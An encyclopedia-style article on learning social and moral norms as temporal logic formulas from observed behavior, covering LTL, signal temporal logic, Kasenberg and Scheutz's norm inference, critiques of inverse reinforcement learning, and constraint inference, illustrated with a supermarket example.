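# Learning social norms and moral rules as temporal logic from observed behavior

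## Norms, temporal logic and learning from behavior

Learning norms from observed behavior is a research problem in artificial intelligence and robotics. Given records of what people or other agents did, a program must infer which rules they were following. Some of this research expresses the rules in temporal logic, a family of formal languages for describing the order of events, with operators such as "always" and "until". Amir Pnueli proposed the best known of these languages in 1977 as a way to verify programs. Temporal logic suits social and moral rules because many of them concern order and duration, and because a person can read, dispute and change a formula. Researchers disagree about whether behavior provides enough evidence to recover such formulas, and about whether formulas are the right way to represent norms.

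### Norms, habits, preferences and goals

A supermarket shopper, for example, must take a basket, pay before leaving and never block the exit. She also wants to buy rice, prefers one brand to another, and always starts with the vegetables. A ceiling camera records all of this behavior as movements across the floor, but only the requirements about the basket, payment and exit are norms.

Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, define a norm as an instruction to perform or avoid an action in some context, provided that enough members of the community follow it and demand this of one another. The demand distinguishes norms, such as queuing for coffee, from widespread preferences, such as putting milk in it, which many people do without requiring it of each other. By the same test, the shopper's vegetables-first route is a habit and the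 rice is her goal, since nobody would reproach her for changing either.

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri distinguishes customs from social norms by people's reasons for conforming. Her chapter *Diagnosing Norms* gives umbrella use as an example of a custom, since people open umbrellas in the rain to stay dry and would do so whatever their neighbors did. People who follow a social norm act on what they expect others to do and what they expect others to think one ought to do. Bicchieri warns that a custom may look identical from outside to a practice that people keep up only because others do. This problem applies to every method that starts from recorded behavior.

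In *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, Bicchieri (2014) writes that moral norms are usually distinguished from social norms by their universal content, such as the ban on harming others without reason, and by an allegiance that does not depend on what others do. For example, "nobody else pays their dues" is a tolerable excuse for breaking a social norm, but "all the other soldiers did it" does not excuse an atrocity. She grants that the line between the two kinds of norm is debatable.

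Researchers also disagree about whether punishment is part of what defines a norm. Bicchieri reports the common understanding that a group enforces its norms by sanctions, which range from ridicule to ostracism. Malle and colleagues leave sanctions out of the definition because a community might keep a norm without ever having to punish anyone. A learner that relies on seeing rule-breakers scolded will therefore learn less in communities where people break fewer rules.

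### Obligation, prohibition and permission

Deontic logic is the logic of "ought" and "may". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) takes obligation as the basic notion and defines the others from it. If O(p) means "it is obligatory that p" and ¬ means "not", then p is forbidden when O(¬p) holds and permissible when it does not. On this definition, whatever is obligatory is also permissible. In everyday speech, "permitted" usually has a narrower meaning, that one may do the thing or leave it. The traditional scheme calls p optional in this case, when neither O(p) nor O(¬p) holds. Malle and colleagues adopt the narrower sense and use a single scale on which 0 is prohibited, 0.5 is permitted and 1 is prescribed. Values in between represent weaker demands, such as those against conduct that people merely frown upon. For the shopper, taking a basket is obligatory, standing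 in the doorway is prohibited, and leafing through a magazine on the way to the till is permitted.

An obligation can hold while people break it, so O(p) does not imply p. A learner therefore cannot assume that whatever someone does is acceptable or that whatever they omit is optional.

### Linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes sequences of moments. At each moment some simple propositions are true and the others are false. For the supermarket four will do: *basket* (she is holding a basket), *pay* (she is paying), *block* (she is standing in the exit doorway) and *out* (she has left). A trace lists which of them are true at each step. LTL joins propositions with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→), and adds four operators for time:

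- X p: p is true at the next step.
- G p: p is true now and at every later step.
- F p: p is true now or at some later step.
- p U q: p stays true until q becomes true, and q does become true.

The three supermarket rules are then F *basket*, ¬*out* U *pay*, and G ¬*block*. Standard LTL is defined over infinite sequences, so in the table the last step of each visit repeats forever. Braces enclose the propositions that are true at a step, and {} means that none are true.

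| Trace | F *basket* | ¬*out* U *pay* | G ¬*block* |
|---|---|---|---|
| {}, {basket}, {basket, pay}, {out} | true | true | true |
| {}, {pay}, {out} | false | true | true |
| {}, {basket}, {out} | true | false | true |
| {}, {basket}, {basket, pay}, {block}, {out} | true | true | false |

A milder rule about the exit uses the operator X. Under G(*block* → X ¬*block*), she may stand in the doorway for one step as long as she moves on at the next. The last trace in the table satisfies this rule.

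Translating a norm into temporal logic can change its meaning. A shopper who finds nothing she wants and goes home violates ¬*out* U *pay*, because "until" requires her to pay eventually. Allowing her to leave takes another proposition, *goods* (she is carrying goods), and a longer formula: (¬(*out* ∧ *goods*) U *pay*) ∨ G ¬(*out* ∧ *goods*). This formula holds if she eventually pays and is never outside with goods before then, or if she is never outside with goods at all. People make this exception without noticing it, but a learner that has only seen paying customers has no evidence for it.

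None of these formulas contains an "ought". *A Semantic Framework for Socially Adaptive Agents* (van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues, 2015) writes norms in LTL for agents that must adapt to new surroundings. It explains that temporal deontic logics are used to reason about which norms are in force, while an LTL norm directly describes the behavior that agents should exhibit. G ¬*block* is true or false of a trace, and it is a norm only because people treat it as one. This approach handles permissions worst, since "she may read a magazine or not" is true of every trace and so excludes nothing.

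### Distances and clock time

Some conventions depend on quantities such as distance. "Do not block the exit" might mean keeping a metre away from the door, and a yes-or-no verdict does not distinguish a near miss from an obstruction. Signal temporal logic (STL) replaces the simple propositions with inequalities over measured quantities and gives the operators time limits. If d is the shopper's distance from the door in metres, G[0,60] (d ≥ 1) means that d stays at one metre or more for sixty seconds.

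STL also comes with a robustness score, a number for how far a signal satisfies or misses a formula. According to the rules in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), an inequality v ≥ ε scores v − ε, negation flips the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two scores and "or" the larger. "Always" takes the smallest score over the whole interval, as *Optimizing Demonstrated Robot Manipulation Skills for Temporal Logic Constraints* (2022) sets out for robots that learn from demonstrations. Suppose a camera measures the distance three times in the minute and reads 4, 2.5 and 1.3 metres:

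min(4 − 1, 2.5 − 1, 1.3 − 1) = 0.3

She satisfies the rule with 30 centimetres to spare. If she had come as close as 0.6 metres to the door, the score would be −0.4. A theorem in *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) guarantees that a positive score means the signal satisfies the formula and a negative score means it violates it. A score of zero is inconclusive, because at exactly one metre both "d ≥ 1" and its negation score zero, though only one of them is true. The score depends only on the worst moment, so a customer who passes the door once at 0.6 metres gets the same −0.4 as one who stands at that distance for the full minute.

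### Demonstrators, learners and rewards

Learning rules from behavior also requires a model of what the person could have done instead. The usual choice is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, and the probability of reaching each possible next state, which depends only on the current state and action. In the supermarket example, a state might record which square of the floor the shopper is standing on and whether she is carrying a basket. The actions are steps in four directions, picking things up, paying and waiting. The result of a step is uncertain because a crowd may stop her from moving.

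Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, use an MDP with a labelling function L, which gives the set L(s) of propositions true in each state s. One visit to the shop yields a trajectory, which is a sequence of states and actions. The labels of its states form a trace, and an LTL formula is true or false of that trace. The demonstrator produces the trajectories, and the learner, which Kasenberg and Scheutz call the apprentice, studies them. There may be several demonstrators, provided they all follow the same rules.

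The established way to learn from demonstrations is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which assigns a number to each state or action, and looks for behavior that collects a lot of reward. IRL instead starts from observed behavior and looks for a reward function under which that behavior makes sense, typically one that separates it as far as possible from random behavior. Kasenberg and Scheutz repeat two criticisms of IRL as a way to learn ethical conduct: human instructors find reward functions hard to understand and correct, and some moral and social goals have too complicated a structure in time for a reward function to represent. Malle and colleagues give the example of an IRL learner that watches students and their teacher. It would conclude that the teacher was breaking the norms, because without further enrichment the method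 cannot tell that some norms apply only to some people.

Like IRL, Kasenberg and Scheutz's method learns from a finite set of trajectories, but it outputs an LTL formula instead of a reward function. It searches for a short formula that explains the trajectories. A formula can be true of the trajectories without explaining them. For example, G ⊤ ("always true") holds for every trajectory, including random wandering. Kasenberg and Scheutz therefore score a formula by how much better the demonstrator does on it than an agent choosing actions at random. They measure this with violation cost, the number of steps that would have to be removed from a trajectory for it to satisfy the formula.

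### Why a rule about the past needs memory

Two customers stand on the square in front of the exit with baskets of groceries, and only one has paid. In the MDP above they are in the same state, and a step forward takes both to the same next state. A reward function over these states must therefore give both the same reward, although one is about to steal. The norm "pay before leaving" depends on history, which these states do not record.

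A designer could add "has paid" to the state by hand, but only a designer who already knows that payment matters, which is the very thing the learner is supposed to find out. LTL offers a general method, because one can translate any LTL formula into a finite automaton, a small machine that reads the labels one step at a time and moves between a fixed number of internal states. For ¬*out* U *pay*, three are enough:

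- q₀, not yet paid: the machine starts here and stays until it reads *pay* or *out*.
- q₁, paid: it comes here from q₀ on reading *pay*, and remains for good.
- q₂, left without paying: it comes here from q₀ on reading *out* without *pay*, and remains for good.

Kasenberg and Scheutz use a deterministic Rabin automaton, which accepts an infinite trace when the machine visits certain states only finitely often and certain others infinitely often. Here it must visit q₂ finitely often and q₁ infinitely often. If a customer loiters among the shelves forever, the formula is false for her trace, and the automaton rejects the trace because it never reaches q₁.

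Running the machine alongside the MDP gives the product MDP. Its states are pairs (s, q), a place in the shop together with a state of the automaton. If δ(q, L(s′)) is the automaton state that follows q when the machine reads the labels of s′, and P(s, a, s′) is the original probability that action a leads from s to s′, then the probability of moving from (s, q) to (s′, q′) is

P(s, a, s′) if q′ = δ(q, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise.

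The customers at the exit are now in different states, (door, q₁) and (door, q₀). The future again depends only on the current state, so the standard planning methods apply. To obey the formula with the highest possible probability, an agent has to steer towards a region of the product where it can stay forever and keep the automaton accepting. Linear programming solves that problem. The drawback is size, since a shop with 500 states becomes a product with up to 1,500.

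A reward function over product states can penalize leaving without paying, so the weakness attributed to IRL comes more from states that record too little than from rewards themselves. But the automaton is built from the formula, so the formula has to be known first.

The same memory can be stored as an extra proposition. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues describe a rescue robot that, on entering a room, must send its teammates a message before it leaves. Their translation adds the proposition "waiting". At each step, either the robot has sent the message or "waiting" is true, and the robot may not leave while "waiting" is true. An agent can check such rules one transition at a time. However, their fragment of LTL leaves out "eventually", so a robot that stays in the room forever without sending the message breaks no rule.

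### Four views of what to learn

Researchers who accept most of this still disagree about what the learner should produce. Kasenberg and Scheutz want an explicit formula that is short enough to read and applies in new environments. Others think people pursue goals and obey limits at the same time, so their systems learn both a reward for the goal, such as shopping, and a set of rules that limit how it is pursued. A third group treats a norm as something a whole community upholds, and infers it from who complies, who doesn't, and what happens to violators. Still others think nobody needs to write the norms down, because a large neural network trained on enough human behavior and language will already have learned them.

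There is recent evidence on how far that last position holds. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put language models into simulated communities, each with one hidden and deliberately arbitrary rule, such as an odd shape of queue or a door that nobody may use. A model had 200 steps to watch its neighbors, see who was publicly sanctioned and work out the rule. The strongest model tested, from a group that included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, finished its task without a violation in 55.3% of test episodes. The models sometimes corrected themselves after being sanctioned, but they learned poorly from what happened to others. *Reading the Room* (2026) gives a reason to expect this difficulty, because norms change too fast and differ too much between communities for knowledge from training to keep up. *NormGym* is weaker evidence about familiar norms, which it was designed to exclude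 and which a trained network is most likely to have learned.

In 2019, Malle and colleagues doubted that an agent could learn norms from observation alone, whatever the approach, because compliance with a prohibition is usually not visible and people rarely praise someone for meeting an ordinary obligation. They recommended giving the agent some known norms at the start and letting it learn the rest.

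The four views differ on several cases in the supermarket. A learner that sees a thousand customers start with the vegetables has to decide whether that is a rule. If it sees one run out without paying during a fire alarm, it has to tell an exception from a theft. If somebody faints in the doorway, a customer who kneels to help blocks the exit, so two norms conflict. A rule that staff treat all customers alike concerns many visits, so it cannot be expressed as a formula about a single trace. Real customers, unlike simulated ones, are hurried and inconsistent. When the manager asks a robot why it stopped someone at the door, it matters whether the robot has a rule that it can state and the manager can correct.

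## The case for learning a norm as one explicit formula

In *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) respond to a proposal by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and two colleagues that machines could come to share human values through IRL. They object that a learned reward is hard to read and correct, and cannot take past events into account. They think agents should store their norms as explicit statements in a logic. Kasenberg and Scheutz published a method the same year for finding one such statement in recorded behavior.

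### Reading and correcting a reward

The complaint that reward functions are hard to read starts from people's expectation that others can explain their behavior. Someone who finds a robot in a queue may want to know why it is there. A good answer might be that it is waiting for a ticket, or that this is how queues work. The numbers in a reward function don't contain either answer. A reward function can also hide what two acts have in common. For example, someone who calls a nurse for a patient in pain and someone who hurries over to hold the patient's hand are following the same norm.

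A shop example shows why correction is difficult. An agent with 50 dollars sees a trinket that costs 30 and is worth 60 to it. If it steals the trinket and gets caught, it loses 100. Buying therefore gains it 30, while stealing gains it 60 − 100p on average, where p is the chance of getting caught. Below p = 0.3 the agent steals, and a learner that applies IRL to its behavior will learn to steal too. Arnold and colleagues accept that learning by observation carries this risk in general. They argue that the learned behavior is hard to correct afterwards because it follows from a balance of several numbers. If the learner kept a list of formulas, the manager could see that ¬*out* U *pay* was missing and add it.

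The argument is weak for a shop this small, because the whole reward function fits in a table of a few lines that anyone could read. It is stronger when the reward depends on thousands of features or comes from a neural network. But Arnold and colleagues did not ask anyone to read or correct either kind of representation, so this part of their case is plausible but untested.

### A norm that no reward over states can carry

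The objection about history is mathematical, and the two customers at the shop exit illustrated it. Arnold and colleagues support it with a world of three states, s₀, s₁ and s₂. From s₀ or s₂ the agent can move only to s₁, and from s₁ it can move to either of the others. Under the first norm, an agent that has left s₀ must go through s₁ to s₂. Under the second, an agent that has left s₂ must go through s₁ and not return to s₂. An obedient agent therefore moves through s₀, s₁, s₂, s₁, s₀ and so on, and the correct move at s₁ alternates between s₂ and s₀.

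According to a standard theorem about MDPs, every reward function has a best policy that always takes the same action in the same state. No such policy can alternate at s₁. At most, a reward function can make both moves equally good, which gives the agent no reason to alternate.

The resulting failure rate is at least half, although Arnold and colleagues put it at half. An agent achieves that minimum by tossing a fair coin at s₁. An agent that always makes the same move there goes back and forth between s₁ and one neighbor, and breaks a norm on every round except possibly the first.

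### Striking out time steps

To search for a formula, a learner needs a measure of how well behavior fits one. True and false are too coarse. G ¬*block* is false of a shopper who pauses in the doorway for a moment and equally false of one who stands there all day. Violation cost separates the two, because it counts the steps that have to be removed. It takes the smallest set that will do, and later steps count for less:

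Viol_φ(τ) = min Σ_{t ∈ N} γᵗ, taken over all sets N for which τ∖N satisfies φ

Here τ is the trajectory, N is a set of step numbers to remove, τ∖N is the trajectory without those steps, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If τ satisfies φ, no steps need to be removed and the cost is 0. The costs below assume γ = 0.9 and steps numbered from 0.

| Behavior | Formula | Steps struck out | Cost |
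|---|---|---|---|
| Stands in the doorway at steps 2 and 3 | G ¬*block* | 2, 3 | 1.54 |
| Stands in the doorway from step 2 to step 11 | G ¬*block* | 2 to 11 | 5.28 |
| Walks out at step 3, comes back and pays at step 6 | ¬*out* U *pay* | 3, 4, 5 | 1.98 |
| Walks out and never pays | ¬*out* U *pay* | none will do | 10 |

The last customer gets the maximum cost, 1/(1 − γ), because removing steps can never add a payment to the visit.

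These costs match ordinary judgment in that coming back to pay is better than never paying. But the measure counts only time, so stealing a pear costs the same as stealing a diamond ring. Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, acknowledge that it assumes a long violation is worse than a short one. Discounting keeps infinite sums finite, but it also lowers the cost of later violations. Two steps in the doorway cost 0.23 if they start at step 20, compared with 1.54 early in the visit.

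### The choice to keep or suspend

The method also needs the expected violation cost of a policy, especially one that picks its actions at random. Kasenberg and Scheutz compute this on the product of the MDP and the automaton, modified so that whenever the agent enters a new state, the automaton can either read that state's labels ("keep") or ignore them ("suspend"). Suspending adds 1 to the violation cost and is equivalent to deleting that time step.

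Let V(s, q) be the expected violation cost from place s when the automaton is in state q, and let π(a | s, q) be the probability that the policy chooses action a there. The method starts from a guess and repeats this update until the values settle:

V(s, q) ← Σ_a π(a | s, q) Σ_s′ P(s, a, s′) · min{ 1 + γV(s′, q), γV(s′, δ(q, L(s′))) }

This is a form of the Bellman equation, which computes a state's value from the values of its possible next states. The minimum is over two options, suspend and keep. Suspending adds 1 and leaves the automaton in q, while keeping adds nothing and moves the automaton to δ(q, L(s′)). The two sums average over the actions the policy might choose and the states those actions might lead to. Because the minimum is inside the sums, the choice comes after the agent has seen which state it reached.

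Without a further rule, keeping every time step would minimize the penalty, at zero. To prevent this, the method first finds the product states from which the automaton can no longer accept, and fixes their penalty at 1/(1 − γ). Suppose the norm is G ¬*block*, and a shopper steps into the doorway once but never blocks it again. With γ = 0.9, suspending that step gives a penalty of 1. Keeping it sends the automaton into a dead end and gives a penalty of 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the method suspends the step.

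### Two ways to score a recording

A recording is finite, but an LTL formula concerns an infinite trace. Kasenberg and Scheutz step through the recording and note, for each state the automaton could be in, the lowest-cost set of suspensions that leads there. At the end of the recording, they add the expected cost of acting at random from then on. They concede that the demonstrator probably did not start acting at random at that point, but assuming continued obedience to the candidate formula would make every candidate look better than the evidence warrants.

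This gives the state-based objective. For recordings τ¹ to τᵐ it is

Obj_S(φ) = Σᵢ Viol_S(τⁱ) − m · V_random(start)

where Viol_S(τⁱ) is the estimated cost of recording i, V_random is the cost of the random policy, and lower scores are better. The subtraction gives the empty rule G ⊤ a score of 0, whereas a rule that the demonstrator keeps and a random agent would often break scores well below 0.

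The action-based objective builds a policy from the demonstrator's choices. In each product state that occurs in the recordings, this policy chooses at random among the actions the demonstrator took there. In all other states, it chooses at random among all available actions. The score is this policy's expected cost minus that of the random policy. It depends on the average outcome of the demonstrator's choices, while the state-based score depends on the recorded outcomes.

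### Searching through formulas

Fit alone is a poor guide, because a long enough formula could describe any set of recordings in detail. Kasenberg and Scheutz therefore also minimize the number of symbols in the formula. They keep every formula that is Pareto efficient, which means that no other formula beats it on both fit and length. A designer must then choose from this shortlist by deciding how much fit to give up for brevity. The method also treats one norm at a time and does not weigh several against each other.

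Kasenberg and Scheutz search for formulas by genetic programming. Each run starts with 100 formulas represented as trees, with operators at the branches and propositions at the leaves. The program swaps branches between formulas, makes random changes and keeps the best results, repeating this for 50 generations. They considered only formulas that begin with G and did 20 runs per experiment. In both of their experiments, the demonstrator was a program that minimized violation cost for a known formula. The learner therefore evaluated behavior by the same measure that had produced it, which would not be guaranteed with a human demonstrator.

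### SlimChance: trying and succeeding

The first test world, SlimChance, has a good state and a bad state. The agent can try or not try. Trying leads to the good state with probability 0.01, and not trying always leads to the bad state. The demonstrator's goal was to satisfy G *good*, so it tried at every step. The good state never appeared in two of its three ten-step recordings.

The state-based objective failed on these recordings. In 18 of 20 runs it produced only G ⊥, a formula that is false of every trace, and in the other two it produced G *good*. Both formulas have two symbols and scored −0.314, so neither fit nor length could separate them. G ⊥ should score 0 under the objective's definition, since the demonstrator and a random agent violate it equally. The −0.314 probably comes from how the program estimates costs after the end of a recording.

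With the action-based objective, G *good* made the shortlist in all 20 runs. Trying at every step raises the chance of the good state from 0.5%, the rate for random choice, to 1%. A score computed from the demonstrator's choices reflects this difference regardless of how the recorded attempts turned out. Moral judgment often needs the same distinction between what someone tries to do and what results. A paramedic who tries to revive every patient and loses nearly all of them is plainly following a norm, but a list of the deaths would not show it.

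To make the distinction, the learner had to know in advance that trying raises the chance of success from 0 to 0.01. Kasenberg and Scheutz assume throughout that the learner knows all the transition probabilities. Without that knowledge, the learner would see an agent repeating an action that seems pointless.

Choosing by fit alone would also have given the wrong formula here. G(*good* ∨ X *good*), which forbids two bad steps in a row, fit better than the true formula, G *good* (−0.940 against −0.462, where lower is better). G *good* stayed on the shortlist because it is three symbols shorter.

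### CleaningWorld: a simpler rule that fits as well

In the second world, a robot vacuums a dirty room and must return to its dock to recharge. The demonstrator followed G((X *vacuum*) U *roomClean*), which requires that, at each step until the room is clean, it vacuums on the following step. The room started with five units of dirt and the robot with three units of battery. After ten steps, with two interruptions for charging, one unit of dirt remained. The world has no randomness, so all three recordings were identical.

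No run put the true formula on its shortlist. The search generated it but discarded it because G(F *roomClean*), "the room becomes clean again and again", has three symbols instead of five and scored slightly better on both objectives (−75.16 against −75.11 on the action-based one). The even shorter G *roomClean* also appeared in all 20 runs, although the room was never clean in the recordings.

Kasenberg and Scheutz argue that the shorter formulas describe the behavior better, since they produce the same trajectories as the true formula in this world. That is fair for prediction in the same room, but norms often concern the means as well as the result. In a house where the robot could push its dirt into the hallway, G *roomClean* would allow that and the true formula would not. The recordings contain no evidence that favors either formula, so the choice depends on a preference for short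 ones.

The method is also slow. One run with the action-based objective took about nine hours on CleaningWorld, which has 77 states and five actions. With 100 formulas in each of 50 generations, that is six or seven seconds per formula. The time for each pass of the Bellman update grows with the square of the number of states, and Kasenberg and Scheutz call much larger problems "certainly intractable". They also say that simple rewards over states would be enough in both test worlds, and that IRL would probably find them faster. The experiments show that the search can work on small problems, but they do not test the argument about history.

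### The robot that must remember consent

Kasenberg and colleagues tried to supply that test in 2018. A robot looks after a sick person and should give care if and only if the person wants it. The person signals consent or withdraws it only now and then, and the robot must remember the latest signal. The state consists of three propositions: whether the robot gave care at the last step, whether the person is giving consent now, and whether the person is withdrawing it now. Each signal comes with probability 0.1 per step, and never both at once. The norm is

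G( (*consentGiven* → ((X *careGiven*) U *consentWithdrawn*)) ∧ (*consentWithdrawn* → ((¬X *careGiven*) U *consentGiven*)) )

Once the person consents, the robot gives care at every following step until the person withdraws consent, then gives none until the person consents again. In each of 500 trials, a planner that followed this formula produced 30 demonstrations of 30 steps each, and a standard IRL algorithm learned a reward function from them. In every trial, the resulting robot chose wrongly in 30% to 70% of its steps, either giving care the person did not want or withholding care the person wanted.

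Kasenberg and colleagues did not run their own method on this problem. They write that it could in principle find the formula but would take a long time. The formula has 15 symbols, three times as many as the one the search failed to return in CleaningWorld. The experiment therefore compares IRL with a planner that was given the correct formula.

The example is weaker evidence against rewards than it appears, for a further reason that Kasenberg and colleagues do not discuss. The proposition *careGiven* records the robot's last action, and the robot needs no other memory to follow the norm. A robot that obeys a signal when there is one and otherwise repeats its last action decides from the current state alone and never breaks the norm. A reward of 1 for every action this policy would choose, and 0 for every other action, makes the policy optimal. An ordinary reward function over states and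 actions can therefore lead the robot to follow the norm.

IRL probably failed because the experimenters gave it one feature per state, so the reward could depend on the state but not on the action. Since the next signal is random whatever the robot does, such a reward favors care everywhere or nowhere. The robot erred in about half the steps, as one would expect if it always gave care or never did. The three-state world, on which the mathematical claim depends, does not have this flaw, because nothing in its middle state records where the agent came from.

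### "Just add it to the state"

Kasenberg and colleagues expect a different objection, that the designer could simply add the person's current preference to the state. They agree that this would solve the problem, but answer that it assumes one of three things. The first is that the designer can foresee every fact about the past that will matter, which they regard as virtually the same as already knowing the norm. The second is that the state contains the agent's entire history, in which case the agent never visits the same state twice and cannot apply what it learned in one state to another. The third is that some mechanism adds the right memory during learning. They accept this option and point out that norm inference is such a mechanism, because it builds an automaton for each candidate formula. They allow that a recurrent neural network might do the same, with less transparency.

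The claim about foresight is too strong. A designer can know that consent matters without knowing what it requires. The designer of the logical learner has already judged that consent matters, because the formula can only contain *consentGiven* if somebody included it among the propositions. Kasenberg and colleagues concede that their method depends on the choice of propositions, and reply that IRL depends on hand-chosen features in the same way.

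A designer could avoid both foreseeing the norm and storing the whole past by adding one bit to the state per proposition, recording whether that proposition has been true so far. For the four propositions of the supermarket, this multiplies 500 states by 16, to 8,000, while the automaton for ¬*out* U *pay* needs 1,500. The extra memory is wasteful, but it lets a reward capture "pay before leaving" without anyone knowing the rule. It would not be enough for consent in general, where the order of the signals matters, and any fixed scheme of this kind fails for some norm. The objection therefore holds wherever designers can guess what sort of memory the norms will need. Otherwise, the learner has to find the memory as well as the norm, and building an automaton from a formula is one way to do it.

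### A demonstrator without norms

The 2018 paper also includes the reverse test, which applies norm inference to an agent that has a reward and no norm. The agent moved on a 4 × 4 grid where each cell carried a random reward, and one move in five did not go as intended. The input was 30 recordings of 30 steps each, with one proposition per cell. A second agent then planned to obey each formula on the resulting shortlist, and Kasenberg and colleagues compared the two agents' rewards. They report that over 50 trials the second agent often did about as well as the first, but they give no average.

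They conclude that looking for norms is safer than using IRL, because IRL can fail when the demonstrator follows a norm, while norm inference gives useful results even when the demonstrator follows none. They cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that treating a thing as if it had beliefs and desires can be a good way to predict its behavior, whether or not it has them.

The test is fairly easy, because an agent with a fixed reward in each cell will usually head for a good cell and stay near it, and a short formula can describe that. The result also counts against the method as a way to learn norms. The grid agent only had preferences among cells, but norm inference still returned rules for it. In the supermarket, it could as easily return "start with the vegetables". This does no harm if a robot only predicts shoppers, but a robot that holds people to the rules it has learned would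 reproach them for their habits.

### Faster searches since 2025

Programs that search for formulas have improved quickly. *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* (Bathie, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2025) presents Bolt, a program that learns formulas in LTL on finite traces. Bolt enumerates all formulas of up to about eight symbols, then looks for ways to combine them with "and" and "or". On more than 15,000 tasks, it was over 100 times faster than earlier tools in 70% of cases, and its formulas were as short or shorter in 98%. The best previous program of its kind was unreliable above 15 symbols.

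This design suits norms, which often consist of several short rules. The consent formula splits into a rule about giving care, with seven symbols, and a rule about withholding it, with eight. Both are short enough for Bolt to enumerate, although nobody appears to have tried it on this case. But Bolt needs labeled examples, including some that violate the unknown formula, and these can be scarce in observed behavior. A camera in a well-run shop, for example, records very few thefts. Kasenberg and Scheutz avoided this requirement by using random behavior in place of bad examples, but Bolt has no such substitute.

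*Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems* (Roy, Pote and colleagues, 2025) studies a setting closer to Kasenberg and Scheutz's. Its program, PriTL, compares whole policies in an uncertain world and returns formulas with a probability attached, such as "with probability above 0.76, never fall into a hole". On an 8 × 8 grid of slippery ice, PriTL took between 2 and 24 seconds on a laptop, with formulas of up to ten symbols. These times are not directly comparable with Kasenberg and Scheutz's nine hours, because PriTL received ten good and ten bad policies as complete models, while they had three short recordings.

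The learned formula also depends on the bad examples. When good policies reached a campsite and avoided the holes, and bad policies only aimed for the campsite, PriTL returned the rule about holes and nothing about the campsite. Such a formula describes what separates the two groups, so it omits any norm that both follow.

Kasenberg and Scheutz suggested in 2017 that a learner might ask the demonstrator to act in new situations. Roy and Huang (2026) develop a related idea in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*. Their learner keeps every formula that agrees with the examples so far, up to 5.1 million of them. It picks two that disagree about some trace and asks a teacher whether that trace is acceptable. Each answer eliminates at least one of the two. In tests, the learner identified all 36 target formulas when it compared all the remaining candidates.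 It needed an average of 6.2 answers beyond ten initial examples, or 2.5 when the traces had to be possible in a given environment.

One such question, whether it is acceptable for the room to become clean without any vacuuming, would settle the matter in CleaningWorld. The teacher in these tests was a program that never made mistakes, and the targets were short. The learner also no longer relies on observation alone, because it asks people what they accept, which is better evidence of a norm than what they do.

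Errors in the recordings remain a serious problem. In *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026) altered a few entries in their traces to imitate faulty sensors. They then searched for the shortest formula that, for each recorded trace, fits some trace close to it. One target was the air-conditioning rule G((*hot* ∧ *occupied*) → X *AC*), which requires the cooling to be on at the step after a room is hot and occupied. In three of four tests their method returned G(*AC* → *occupied*), which drops the temperature condition and reverses the implication.

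The original rule requires cooling the room when people are in it. The learned rule prohibits cooling an empty room, so leaving people in a hot room does not violate it. If the care robot's rule were reversed in the same way, a duty to help a person who has asked would become a ban on helping anyone who has not, and a robot that never helped anybody would comply.

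## The case for a learned reward bounded by learned rules

When Kasenberg and colleagues applied norm inference to an agent that had only preferences, it returned rules because it could output nothing else. Other researchers have the learner infer both a reward for what people are trying to achieve and rules for what they will not do on the way. The reward then accounts for the shopper's rice, and the rules account for the blocked exit. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2019) argue that a simple reward with hard limits often describes behavior more concisely than a reward alone. According to *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026), most work on values in reinforcement learning assumes this kind of agent, which maximizes a nonmoral reward under ethical constraints.

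### Setting the weight of a violation to zero

Scobee and Sastry start from the maximum entropy model, a common choice in IRL. It treats people as imperfect optimizers, who are more likely to take a trajectory the more reward it earns. The probability of a trajectory ξ with total reward R(ξ) is

P(ξ) = e^R(ξ) / Z

where Z is the sum of e^R over all possible trajectories, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The formula holds exactly only in worlds without chance. A rule C is a set of forbidden pairs of state and action. Under the rule, any trajectory that contains a forbidden pair has weight 0 instead of e^R(ξ), and Z shrinks accordingly.

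Suppose a lawn lies between a park gate and a café, and the reward favors short walks. The routes around the lawn have a combined weight of 7 and the routes across it a combined weight of 3, so the model predicts that 30% of walkers will cross. Ten people walk to the café and none of them crosses. A rule against crossing removes the weight of 3, which reduces the total from 10 to 7. Each of the ten walks becomes 1/0.7 ≈ 1.43 times as probable as before, and all ten together become (1/0.7)^10 ≈ 35 times as probable.

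A rule that removes a share p of the probability multiplies the likelihood of N demonstrations by (1/(1 − p))^N if none of them breaks it. The learner therefore looks for the rule that removes the most probability without ruling out any demonstration. With ten walkers, a ban on crossing a flower bed that only 1% would otherwise have crossed multiplies the likelihood by about 1.1, which is almost no evidence for the ban.

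The probability that the rule exists depends on how probable it was beforehand as well as on the factor of 35. Scobee and Sastry assume that all rules are equally probable beforehand. Someone who believes that one lawn in a hundred has such a ban should put its probability at about 26% after watching the ten walkers.

### Adding rules one at a time

Without restrictions, the best-scoring rule is always the one that forbids all unobserved behavior. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by considering only bans on a single state, action or feature, such as standing on grass. Their program repeatedly adds the ban that removes the most remaining probability, recalculating the predictions each time. After two rounds, the chosen bans are guaranteed to remove at least 75% as much probability as the best possible pair, and after three rounds at least 70% as much as the best three.

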